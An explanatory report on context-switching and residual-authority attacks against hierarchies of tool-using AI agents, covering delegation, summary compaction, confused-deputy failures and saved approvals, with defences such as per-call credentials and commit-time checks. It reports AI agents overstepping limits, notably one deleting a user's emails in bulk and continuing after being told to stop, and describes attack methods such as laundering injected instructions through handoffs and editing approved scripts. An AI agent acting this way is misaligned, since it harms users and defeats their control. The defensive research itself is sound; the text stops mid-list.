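# Context-switching attacks on hierarchies of AI agents

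## What authorisation context is and how a change of topic can lose it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can send an email, query a database or pay a bill. In an agent hierarchy, an orchestrator receives the user's request and divides the work among sub-agents, which may divide it further among their own sub-agents. Each model runs inside a harness, the ordinary software that assembles the text the model reads and carries out the tool calls it writes. When one agent passes a task to another, which is called a handoff, the receiving agent often has only the accompanying message to go on.

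A context-switching attack on such a hierarchy alternates harmless and sensitive requests until an agent in the middle applies a permission to the wrong request or loses a restriction. The attacker does not need to steal a password. The payment tool can work as intended, and the agent that calls it can hold a valid credential, even though nobody has authorised that particular payment.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, review 89 sources on the problem and arrange the parties in five layers: the human user, the operator who configures and deploys the system, the orchestrator, the sub-agents, and the tool endpoints (databases, file systems, outside services) that perform the final operation. Legitimate authority starts with the user, within whatever the operator permits, and should only narrow as it passes down the layers,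 a rule known as attenuation. They also map where each piece of content came from. Both maps matter for an email inbox, because the agent needs permission to read it and it contains text that strangers wrote. When an agent calls a tool, the first map shows what authority is available, and the second shows whether the call may use that authority, given where the content behind it came from.

### The facts behind a permission

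Authorisation context means the facts that decide whether an agent may take an action: who asked, for what task, within what limits and until when. Whether a tool call is right or wrong depends on these facts. For example, the same command, "Delete file 13", may be a routine clean-up or may destroy somebody's data.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn this idea into a definition. At each step an agent has an execution context, which they write as C = (p, Tr, M, E, S, G):

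- p is the user's prompt, the request that started the task
- Tr is the trajectory, the list of actions so far and what came back from each
- M is the memory that persists between tasks and sessions
- E is the state of the outside systems, such as the contents of a shopping cart
- S is the set of sources the system has authenticated at that moment
- G is a graph of permissions, recording which source may reach or influence which other

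The authorisation context records whom the agent may trust, what objective the user authorised, what has happened so far and which information flows the rules permit.

Under their definition, an action is secure only if it passes four tests against that context. Their example is an assistant that finds recipes and orders ingredients. Task alignment fails if the assistant starts browsing flight prices. Action alignment fails if it switches on the microphone to pick up hints about dinner, because the overall task is still cooking but this step doesn't belong in it. Source authorisation fails if the assistant obeys an instruction on a recipe page to charge a particular payment card, since only the user may choose the card. Data isolation fails if the assistant mentions one user's grocery budget to another.

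The formula that combines the four has a flaw. It requires action alignment, but it also counts source authorisation as satisfied if every source behind the action is authenticated *or* the action is aligned. Any action that meets the first requirement therefore meets the second, so the source test never rejects an action by itself. The formula would allow the payment-card case, which Siu and colleagues describe as a violation. Their written description is a better guide here than their formula. The difference matters for any agent that handles invoices, because an invoice is a document from an outsider that contains payment instructions.

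The framework has two further limits that matter for hierarchies. To apply its tests, somebody must determine which inputs caused an action, where they came from and whether the action serves the objective. Siu and colleagues call the functions that would determine this oracles, and they concede that real systems only approximate them, for instance by asking another language model to judge. They also built the framework for a single agent acting for a single user, and it does not specify how the authorisation context passes from agent A to agent B when A delegates a subtask.

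Surapani and colleagues come closer to listing what ought to cross. They describe a tool call by its ordered chain of principals, the operation, its target, its arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and the evidence of provenance. In this report, a principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an action happens, but they also apply the word to agents. They offer the list as a shared vocabulary and do not claim it is a formal semantics. It explicitly includes scope and time, the two items that are most easily lost in a conversation.

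### Three attacks with one name

The term "context-switching attack" had a meaning before anyone applied it to hierarchies of AI agents, and a search for it will mostly return results about other things.

The oldest use of "context switching" comes from prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model should treat only as data. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts, trying to make three models output a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. Competitors solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days, and the organisers sorted their methods into a taxonomy. Kuka's *Context Switching Attack*, a short guide based partly on that taxonomy (updated March 2025), divides context switching into three types, all of which can occur within a single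 input to one model. The attacker adds further instructions to the existing text, writes something that looks like the end of the current task and then starts a new one, or uses rows of dashes, equals signs or blank space to suggest a boundary. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) calls the same component a "context-break" and compares it to the punctuation that lets an attacker escape from a text field into a database command.

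A second meaning of the term applies to whole conversations. *Context-Switch Attacks* (Holder and Sadler, 2025) uses it for covertly steering a dialogue towards sensitive or malicious ends, as a fraudster might, and presents a detector for such steering. The attacker does not need to forge a boundary, because each message can look like a natural continuation of the last.

The third use, covered here, is the loss of authorisation in a hierarchy. Each message may be harmless on its own, and the topics may change openly. The damage occurs when agents passing work to one another apply a permission or restriction from one request to a different request, or lose it.

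Searches of preprints and the wider web on 4 December 2026 found no direct experiment on this third kind, one that rapidly switches topics on a whole hierarchy and measures whether its agents keep the permissions separate. The nearest studies each test a part of it. *MasDrift* (2026) tracks a user's limits through a hierarchy during ordinary tasks, with no attacker. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) tests the reuse of an earlier approval after the circumstances of the approved action have changed. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) covers attacks such as poisoned memory, messages injected between agents and faked agent identities. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) reports that in single conversations, models often miss a change of topic and carry over earlier material that no longer applies. It seems reasonable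 to expect these weaknesses to combine, but it is an open empirical question whether rapid switching does more harm than one careless handoff or one old approval can already do.

### Four requests to one orchestrator

Suppose two invoices are unpaid, one of 400 from supplier A and one of 900 from supplier B. The orchestrator can call a mail sub-agent and a finance sub-agent, which has tools for reading invoices and making payments. As the conversation grows, the harness replaces older messages with a short summary to save space. The user makes four requests in a row.

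| Request | What the user authorised | What the orchestrator remembers | What the finance sub-agent receives | Where the authority could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the unpaid invoices, read only | Reading the invoices and nothing else | The request, the read-only limit and the text of both invoices | "Summarise the unpaid invoices" | The handoff omits the limit, while the sub-agent still has its payment tool |
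| Pay supplier A the 400 | One payment, of 400, to supplier A | The approval, next to the older read-only limit | "Pay 400 to supplier A. The user has approved." | An exception for one payment starts to look like the end of the read-only rule |
| Write a lunch invitation | Drafting an invitation | The invitation, plus a summary: "User reviewed invoices and approved payment" | Nothing | The summary drops the payee, the amount and the fact that the approval covered one payment |
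| "Pay the other one too" | A further payment, with neither payee nor amount stated | The summary and the new message | "Pay 900 to supplier B. The user has approved payments." | The sub-agent cannot separate the user's words from the orchestrator's additions |

The last row is awkward because the user did ask for a payment. A human bookkeeper would probably guess that "the other one" means supplier B, and would probably be right. But the words don't specify the payee or the amount, so the orchestrator has to fill them in from the invoices and its shortened record of the conversation. The result then appears in the handoff as something the user approved. If supplier B has meanwhile sent a corrected invoice for 9,000, "the other one" may now refer to an amount the user has never seen. The orchestrator could also misread the phrase and pay supplier A twice.

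No attacker has appeared so far, but one could enter at several points. If the conversation takes place in a shared channel, a colleague with no authority over payments could write the fourth message and benefit from the approval in the second. A supplier could word an invoice so that the orchestrator's summary describes it as already agreed. In either case, the lunch invitation helps the attacker because it puts distance between the approval and its reuse, and makes the harness more likely to compress the part of the conversation that contained the limits.

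*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of attacks on multi-agent web systems, documents a loss of this kind. A file-handling agent saved a file containing the login details of a browser session, then returned control to the agent that had assigned the job. Later, a research agent following instructions from a web forum asked the file-handling agent to upload that file. The file-handling agent no longer had the context that the contents were sensitive, although it had saved them itself, and it sent them to the attacker's server. The forum's instructions had been summarised again at each handoff between agents, and by the end they looked like a routine engineering task. A better memory in the orchestrator might not have helped, because the agent that uploaded the file saw only the last summary.

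The example also doesn't fit neatly into the definition by Siu and colleagues. Their context contains one prompt, p, from which the authorised objective follows, but the example has four. Any payment is a violation if p is the first request, whereas a payment to supplier B looks aligned if p is the fourth. The formalism gives no rule for choosing among the prompts. In practice, the choice depends on how the orchestrator interprets the conversation, and the attack disrupts that interpretation.

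### The confused deputy

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that uses its privileges for someone who is not entitled to them. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on how people used the language, so it gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX, which held both the statistics file and the billing records. A user then named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

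The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, for a different purpose. Hardy explains that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Checking file names looked hopeless because users had good reasons to name files in other directories, the billing file was not the only sensitive one, and somebody might have a legitimate reason to write to SYSX. The engineers added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, then found that some applications needed more than two. The rules for opening a file took fourteen logical operators the last time Hardy wrote them down.

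His preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants specified actions on it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file. The user would give it another for the debugging output, and could give it only capabilities the user already held. Because the same token identifies a file and grants permission to write to it, the compiler cannot use the wrong authority by accident.

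The finance sub-agent is in much the same position as the compiler because it has a standing credential for payments and also receives instructions that carry somebody else's authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a form of this problem between agents, in which an agent without a permission asks one that has it, and the second accepts the request as a sanctioned instruction. In the example, the mail sub-agent might ask the finance sub-agent to pay the restaurant a deposit. The lunch was real and the user had asked for an invitation, but nobody had authorised spending money on it.

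The fourth request is a subtler case. Siu and colleagues define a confused deputy by a gap in the permission graph, where the agent is permitted to reach a resource and the user is not. But this user may well have the right to pay supplier B. The agent confuses two grants from the same user, one made a few minutes ago for a specific payee and amount, and one made just now that specifies neither. A graph that records only who may reach what can't reveal this error, because it doesn't include payee, amount or number of uses.

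### Checking every action

Thirteen years before Hardy's note, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles that security engineers still use. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. This applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it depends on a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism towards proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check, because the system must update every remembered result whenever the authority changes.

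A line such as "user approved payment" in an orchestrator's summary is a remembered authority check, and a poor one, because nothing updates it when the user changes their mind. The warning from 1975 concerns this kind of failure, where the authority changes but the record of it does not. A context switch creates a second problem, because an old approval can be applied to a new request even when the user has not changed their mind. The user's approval to pay 400 to supplier A was valid when given and is still recorded accurately, but it does not cover a payment to supplier B.

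Per-request authorisation means deciding afresh, for every action, whether the agent may take it. A stateless check is an authorisation decision based on the request, its credentials and current policy, without relying on memory of the conversation. A system can have one without the other, because deciding afresh each time doesn't determine what information the decision uses. For example, a harness might use a second model to approve every payment after reading the conversation summary. This is per-request authorisation but not a stateless check, and the second model can repeat the orchestrator's mistake because it reads the same damaged summary.

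Surapani and colleagues argue that the authorisation decision should be made when an agent calls a tool, because identity, intent, permission and provenance have to be considered together at that point. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that an agent taking over a task should tie any action that changes something to the current principal, policy, target and scope. It adds, "Natural-language continuity must not widen authority." *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* compares four existing frameworks that put their controls in different places. One relies on the application or its middleware, another on graph routing, a third on tools and approvals set for each agent, and the fourth on layered tool policies.

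In the invoice example, the harness issues a read-only credential for the first request. The handoff may still drop the words "read only", but any attempt to pay will fail at the payment service. For the second request, the harness issues a credential for a payment of 400 to supplier A, and the call matches it. The lunch invitation involves no financial credential. On the fourth request, the finance sub-agent tries to pay 900 to supplier B, but the only payment credential available is for a different payee and sum, so the call fails the check. The harness can then show the user "supplier B, 900" and ask for approval, which creates a new credential with those terms. This adds one question, but it lets the user see the amount before the money leaves.

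A stateless check can also respond to a change of mind, provided it consults current policy each time. If the user writes "stop all payments" while a sub-agent is halfway through a batch, the next call fails. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* requires that, in long chains of delegation, withdrawing a permission in the middle of a task must interrupt the agents; a check at the start is insufficient. Saltzer and Schroeder had already observed that an owner may not be able to wait for a user to finish, but that withdrawing access immediately may severely disrupt the user's work.

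How much protection these checks give depends on the credentials. In Hardy's story, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the billing file and, because it could, allowed the write. Similarly, if the finance sub-agent holds one broad credential for all payments, a check on every call will approve a payment of 900 to supplier B, even if each decision is made afresh and independently of the conversation. A credential meant for one payment to supplier A can also be used twice if the check has no record of past use, because the payee and amount still match and the policy has not changed. Reusing a valid approval for an action it was never meant to cover is called replay. Preventing it requires a record of each use, for instance in the payment service's own ledger.

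*Bounded Agents* (2026) lists further failures that checking each request in isolation would miss. An agent may take actions that its permissions allow but its task does not require. A sub-agent may try to use more authority than it received, or pass authority on without narrowing it. An agent may also combine permitted actions into a result that nobody would have permitted. The lunch invitation could be an example of the last. The user authorised an agent to read the invoices and later authorised an invitation. If the guests include someone from supplier A, the orchestrator, with both topics in its context, might add a friendly line about what supplier B charges. Each of the two actions would pass its own check, but the company would have disclosed a competitor's prices to supplier A.

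## Studies of topic changes within one conversation

Part of the failure occurs even with a single agent. A language model reads the whole conversation before each reply, so earlier topics can influence its answer to a later, unrelated question. Researchers first measured how this affects accuracy. More recent experiments test whether an agent still follows an earlier instruction and whether it writes to the right person.

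### Accuracy after a change of task

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, filled a conversation with examples of one task and then asked a model a question from another. They used five datasets: news articles to summarise, film reviews to label as positive or negative, questions about tweets, and multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra and on human ageing. These gave 15 different task switches. They supplied correct answers to the earlier questions so that a model's early mistakes could not cause later ones. They compared the model's accuracy on the final question with and without the earlier conversation.

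Algebra produced some of the largest falls. The changes below are relative to each model's accuracy with no history.

| Model | Algebra accuracy with no history | Change after six news summaries | Change after six film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31% | −10% | +2% |
| GPT-4 | 59% | −8% | −9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | −19% | −13% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | −23% | +12% |

The percentages make the effect look bigger than it was, because the algebra test had only 99 questions. Mistral got 21 of them right with no history, so a fall of 23% is about five questions. Each question had four options, so guessing would get about 25 right, and Mistral was no better than chance to begin with. GPT-4's fall after the news summaries was also only four or five questions. The film-review test had more than 1,000 items, so its results are steadier. Switching to it from another task changed accuracy by less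 than 3% in every case but one, a 5% fall for Llama after algebra.

Gupta and colleagues also wanted a measure that would work on live conversations, where nobody has the correct answers. They took the answer r\* that a model gives to a question u with no history, and measured how much less likely that answer becomes after a history h:

τ = average of log [ P(r\* | u) / P(r\* | u, h) ]

A τ above zero means that the conversation history has made the model's original answer less likely. For Llama, τ was 9.9 when film reviews preceded algebra, but 31.5 when the earlier questions were also algebra, even though accuracy barely changed in that case. The measure seems to respond to any change in how the model words its answer, so a high τ doesn't show that switching tasks did harm.

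It is still unclear why some switches hurt performance and others help. The length of the earlier answers did not predict the damage, and the degree of difference between the two tasks predicted it only weakly. As a control, the researchers put random conversations before the final question. They concluded that the change of task was mainly responsible, but random conversations also noticeably changed Llama's algebra score, so I would not rely on that conclusion for Llama.

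The closest study to a repetition on newer models is *Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026), which tested GPT-4.1-mini, Gemma-3n, Qwen3-VL and Pixtral on six tasks, three of which involved images. After three exchanges, switching from film reviews to mathematics questions lowered GPT-4.1-mini's performance by 15.7%. After five exchanges, switching from text to images lowered performance by 19% to 43%, depending on the model, while switching from images to text lowered it by less than 8%.

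These figures can't be compared with the ones from 2024 because the baseline is different. Kawarada and colleagues compared an unrelated history with a history of the same task. Examples of the same task usually help a model, so some of the measured drop in performance may come from losing that help. Some of the drop also comes from the style of the answers. After mathematics questions, GPT-4.1-mini's answers to simple questions about pictures grew from an average of 1.7 words to 3.7, and "Yes, the leaves are large" can lose marks where the expected answer is "yes". The experiment used no flagship models, and it provides little evidence about rapid alternation because each conversation had only one switch.

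Both studies measured task performance. Neither gave a model a permission or a limit, and a lower algebra score cannot be converted into a rate of unauthorised actions. Gupta and colleagues define a robust model as one whose answer after a switch does not depend on the history at all. This definition suits an algebra question but not the invoice example, where a model that ignored everything before the lunch invitation would also forget the read-only limit. The orchestrator has to keep that limit across the change of topic without extending the approval for supplier A to supplier B. A test of this would need a history that contains both the limit and the approval.

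### Instructions lost in a summary

The harness sometimes loses information when it summarises older messages, a step developers call compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow rules after compaction. Each test conversation opened with a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, followed by a long run of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule.

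None of the seven models broke the rule while it was still in their context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of attempts. The rate varied widely by model: 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1. When the models were never given the rule, they took the action it forbids in 47% of attempts.

Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek took the forbidden action more often after the rule was compacted (16 of 27 attempts, or 59%) than when it had no rule (10 of 27, or 37%). This evidence is thin, because the samples are small and, across all seven models, the action was less common after compaction than with no rule.

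The evidence on the mechanism is better. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where a separate model judged that the summary still contained it. They broke it in 38% of the 315 episodes where the summary was judged to have omitted it, though some of these included a deliberate attempt to cause the omission. Length alone did not explain the failure, since GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule throughout a long, uncompacted conversation. Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of attempts after reading its own summaries and in 53% after reading DeepSeek's. GLM's perfect score in the main test therefore came largely from how it writes summaries.

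Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as spending limits, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. Models are already trained to refuse many requests that would break general safety norms, but they can't learn from training that a particular user wants her invoices read and not paid. The effect also depended on where the rule appeared. Violations did not rise when it was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many harnesses keep intact, but rose by 50 points when it was an instruction from the user, like the read-only limit in the invoice example.

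How far these rates apply to real systems depends on their settings. Chen, the preprint's sole author, deliberately kept the summaries short. Raising the word budget from 15 to 300 reduced violations from 28% to 7%. But a long-running agent compacts its history many times, and violations reached 78% after four rounds of compaction. The failure also appeared with the memory components of several widely used agent frameworks, though those runs were few and mostly used DeepSeek.

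The harness can pin the rule by copying it out of the conversation and putting it back, word for word, after each compaction. This reduced violations to zero and used about 47 tokens, or a few dozen words. In a separate test, agents with a pinned rule still completed 99% of the actions it permitted. Keeping the oldest messages intact also gave zero violations, but I think only because the rule in these tests always came first. That method would not protect a limit that the user adds halfway through.

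Pinning works only for a rule that the harness can recognise and quote, and the pinned rule is still one piece of text among others. When the recent conversation contained a forged notice cancelling the pinned rule, presented as having the operator's authority, models broke the rule in 17% of attempts. Chen concludes that a full solution must convey the operator's authority through a channel outside the text the model reads.

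### The deleted emails

A widely reported incident looks like the same failure outside the laboratory. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on her computer. Willison (2026), who reproduced her posts of 23 February, records that she had asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails in bulk. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer.

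She blamed compaction. Fortune (2026) reported that the same workflow had behaved properly in a small test inbox for weeks, but her real inbox was large enough that the harness summarised the history, and she said the summary had lost her original instruction. That would fit Chen's results. One of the agent's commands mentioned a list of emails to keep, so it evidently still had some record of its job, even if the instruction to wait was gone.

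But nobody seems to have confirmed the cause independently. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which Yue said she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed something. The extent of the damage is also uncertain. Fortune wrote that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it reportedly tried to delete her emails.

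Losing an old instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, because those messages were new. The harness may not have passed them to the model while it was working through its commands, or the model may have read them and continued anyway. It is unclear from the public accounts which happened. Either way, the instruction to wait was only text, and the agent was still able to delete email. If its access had been read-only, the worst result of losing the instruction would have been a bad suggestion.

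### Messages to the wrong person

An agent can also lose track of whom it is writing to, even when the correct name is on the screen. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collected such failures from agents working in simulated offices and on test websites. In one case, an agent at an imaginary software company had to tell two colleagues, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, that their passwords were invalid. It wrote to Mike and then tried to open its private conversation with Mark. The click failed, and the screen still showed the conversation with Mike. The agent carried on as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

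To test whether agents notice when a switch fails, the researchers took recordings of agents at work and found the steps where an agent moved from one private conversation to another. They replaced the screen that followed with a copy of the screen before, so that the switch appeared to have failed, and asked each model for its next action. A good response was to notice the failure and try again. Some models took the right action, such as repeating the click, but showed no sign of having noticed the failure. The researchers scored these responses as incomplete.

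The rate at which models missed a visible failure ranged from 21% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56% for two Llama models, with GPT-4o at 39%. These rates include failed actions on ordinary websites, so they don't measure how often passwords leaked. A language model did the scoring, and it agreed with human labels on only about 76% of a sample of 160 cases. The models tested are now old.

Zhang and colleagues chose situations that arise in normal use, such as a slow page or a click that lands on the edge of a button, with no attacker involved. The agent still lost authorisation context. The task allowed it to discuss Mark's password only with Mark, but it kept the permission and lost track of who it was talking to.

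The error can then get worse if Mike replies with a new password for himself. The agent, which takes the conversation to be with Mark, may record it as Mark's choice and set it on both accounts. Mike would then know the password to Mark's account just from answering a message.

The tool's design made the mistake easier to make. The agent sent messages by typing into a numbered box on the page, so its command contained the text but no recipient, and the message went to whichever conversation was open. A check of the command alone would not have caught the error. If the tool had required a recipient for every message, the agent would have had to write "Mark Johnson", and the failed click would not have mattered.

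### Detecting a change of subject

If changes of subject are risky, one possible defence is to watch for them. The detector by Holder and Sadler has two layers. One looks for sensitive keywords and for phrases typical of attacks. The other uses BERT, an older language model, to turn text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are similar. It then measures the cosine similarity between two vectors a and b:

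cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The detector raises a warning if the similarity is below 0.70. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two. If one message's vector is (1, 0) and the next message's is (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.8 and there is no warning. If the next message's vector is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the similarity is 0.6 and the detector raises a warning.

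Holder and Sadler tested the detector on 70 transcripts of various frauds, each containing one side of a conversation, and it caught every attack. The keyword layer raised 1.93 alerts per transcript with no false positives. The semantic layer added 1.84 warnings per transcript and caught four attacks that contained no sensitive keywords. But roughly a third of its warnings came from harmless changes of subject, such as confirming an address.

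All 70 transcripts contained an attack, so a detector that flagged every conversation would also have scored 100%. The keyword layer's error-free record has the same weakness. A word like "password" is a good sign of fraud when every transcript is fraudulent, but people on a real help desk also mention passwords often in legitimate conversations.

Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations a day and ten of them contain an attack. With a recall of 100%, the detector catches all ten. It may also flag some of the other 9,990, depending on its false-alarm rate for ordinary conversations. A test made only of attacks cannot measure that rate, so the rates below are assumptions.

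| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Real attacks per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 10% | 999 | 10 | 1% |
| 40% | 3,996 | 10 | 0.25% |

A third of 1.84 warnings is about 0.6 harmless warnings per transcript, so the 40% rate in the last row is quite possible if ordinary conversations change subject about as often and the warnings are spread fairly evenly among them. At that rate, staff would have to read 400 flagged conversations to find one attack, and they would probably stop reading them.

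A lower threshold would produce fewer false alarms but make gradual attacks easier. Holder and Sadler acknowledge this trade-off and recommend adaptive thresholds and several stages of escalation. A similarity threshold of 0.70 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If the detector compares each message only with the previous one, an attacker can turn the conversation 30 degrees at a time. Each step has a similarity of 0.87 and passes, and after three steps the conversation is at right angles to where it began. Spreading the steps over several conversations would make them even harder to detect.

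Authorisation raises a more basic problem that better thresholds would not fix, because similarity of subject is a poor guide to whether a permission applies. In the invoice example, the detector would probably flag the lunch invitation, which is harmless. Without the invitation, the user would approve 400 for supplier A and the next message would be "Pay the other one too". The detector would have little reason to flag that message, since the subject has hardly changed, but the approval covers neither the new payee nor the new amount.

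## Approvals reused after the task has changed

When a harness summarises a conversation, it can lose the limits the user set. Approvals often last longer, because many agents save them in a file outside the conversation, where summaries and changes of topic don't affect them. If a user approves a command for one project on Monday, the agent may run a similar one for a different project on Friday without asking. *When Consent Outlives Context*, a paper from September 2026, uses the term "residual authority" for permission that outlasts the reason for granting it. In a residual-authority replay, an attacker arranges for this permission to cover a harmful action.

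### How an agent stores and matches an approval

Coding agents run commands on the user's own computer and normally pause before a risky one to ask. The user can often allow the action once or allow it always. Choosing "always" typically leads to four steps:

1. The harness keeps some details of the action, such as the name of the tool or the first word of the command, and discards the rest.
2. It saves those details in a settings file as a rule.
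3. When the agent proposes another action, perhaps in a new session, the harness compares it with the saved rules.
4. If a rule matches, the action runs without a prompt. Otherwise, the harness asks the user.

The scope of an approval depends on what the agent saves. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, saves only the name of the command. If a user lets it run `chmod` on `note.txt` to change who may open that file, the saved rule covers `chmod` on every file, even though the user saw the whole command on the screen.

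The researchers read the source code of eight production agents to trace how approvals become rules. They checked their reading by approving an action, then changing one detail at a time and noting when the agent asked for approval again. Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode save reusable rules. Cline and Continue rely on configuration settings, OpenHands keeps an approval within one conversation, and Aider saves refusals.

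The researchers also measured how quickly the rules build up. They applied each of the four rule systems to as many as 64 harmless tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and then to actions from other tasks. For an action a, they calculated:

exposure = P(harness allows a with the saved rules | harness would not allow a without them)

| Agent | What a saved rule contains | Exposure after 64 tasks |
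|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The name of the command | 84% |
| Codex | The opening words of the command | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after a single task because its rule for the shell, the tool that runs commands, covers every command the agent might run. OpenCode's rules are stricter as written than Codex's, but the two ended up with nearly the same result because exposure also depends on how closely new work resembles old work.

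In the invoice example, clicking "always allow" for the payment to supplier A could save a rule that contains only the tool's name. Like the broad payment credential discussed earlier, that rule would also allow payments to supplier B.

### The same command with a different effect

Reusing an approval can be unsafe even when the command is identical, because the effect of a command depends on things outside it. A command to run a script does whatever the script contains at that moment. If somebody edits the script after the user approves the command, the old approval covers the new contents.

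The researchers demonstrated this with Goose, an open-source agent, on a task that involved running a benchmark script supplied with the project. During a clean run, Goose asked to use the shell and the researchers' software chose "always allow". They then added a harmless command to the script to create a marker file, leaving the task and the rest of the script unchanged. When Goose started again with no saved permissions, it asked for approval, the software refused, and no marker appeared. When they restored the saved permission, Goose ran the altered script without asking and the marker appeared. All five repetitions gave the same result.

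The language model made no mistake, because the user had asked it to run the script. Training a model to resist hidden instructions would not prevent this attack, which can work without the model reading any. The attacker still needs a way to alter the script, such as contributing to a shared project.

In a wider test, the researchers searched 90 Terminal-Bench tasks for five kinds of change: a different program behind the same command name, new contents in a script, a replaced software library, an altered configuration, and a different project behind the same relative path. They kept 55 cases in which the relevant part of the action stayed identical, the original job still ran, and the change had a visible effect. Codex and Goose ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and Gemini CLI on Gemini 3.1 Flash.

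Saved approvals raised the success rate of these attacks by 24.9 percentage points on average. Goose became more vulnerable to four of the five kinds of change and Gemini CLI to three, while Codex showed only limited increases. Changing a script's contents had the largest effect, at 90 points for Goose, 60 for Gemini CLI and 30 for Codex, but those figures come from only two cases, each run five times. The overall average mostly reflects swapped programs and libraries, which account for 41 of the 55 cases. The simulated harm was always a marker file in an isolated container.

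### Approvals that build up through ordinary use

An attacker could plan a series of innocent tasks to collect the permissions needed for a later harmful action. The researchers describe starting with that action, identifying the approvals it would require, and then finding ordinary tasks that would prompt the user for them. Their largest experiment involved no such planning, so it shows what can happen by accident.

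It used 508 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does a user's task in a simulated bank, chat workspace, travel service or office while a tool returns text meant to divert it. The researchers gave the agent approvals from up to 64 earlier harmless tasks, chosen without checking whether the approvals would help the attack. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Tool-level rules, 1 task | Tool-level, 8 tasks | Tool-level, 64 tasks | Rules for a group of resources, 64 tasks | Rules for an exact resource, 64 tasks |
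|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7.2% | 21.3% | 35.1% | 11.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3% | 17.5% | 27.9% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.2% | 13.6% | 23.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.7% | 8.7% | 11.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A rule for a group of resources might cover every email address at one company, while a rule for an exact resource covers a single address.

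The success rate is the product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(no prompt | attempt) × P(success | no prompt)

For GPT-4.1 after 64 tasks, this is 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687, or about 0.279. With no saved approvals, GPT-4.1 attempted the harmful action almost as often, in 37% of cases, but the harness stopped it every time. The history barely changed the model's behaviour, but it removed almost all the prompts that would have stopped the harmful action. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted the harmful action in only one of the 508 cases, so the same approvals made no difference.

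The starting rate was zero because the harness blocked every action that reached a prompt, as a user who always refuses would. A user who approves without reading would have let some attacks through from the start. The 35-point rise for Gemini therefore measures how much prompts protect an attentive user, and it would be smaller for a careless one.

Even with exact rules, between 1% and 4% of attacks succeeded on the four models that were clearly affected. An old approval to write to a particular address still matches if a later attack uses that address. Tying each permission to its task reduced the success rate to zero, but the user then has to approve the same action again for each new task that needs it.

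### Checking authority when the action takes effect

An approval can also go out of date within a single task. An agent may read the approval, spend several minutes preparing the action and then carry it out after the circumstances have changed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorisation as a remedy. The service that carries out the action, such as a payment system, checks the authority and makes the change in one indivisible operation, so nothing can happen between the two.

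The service looks for a complete justification with these parts:

- a live approval for this exact action
- current versions of the facts on which the approval depended
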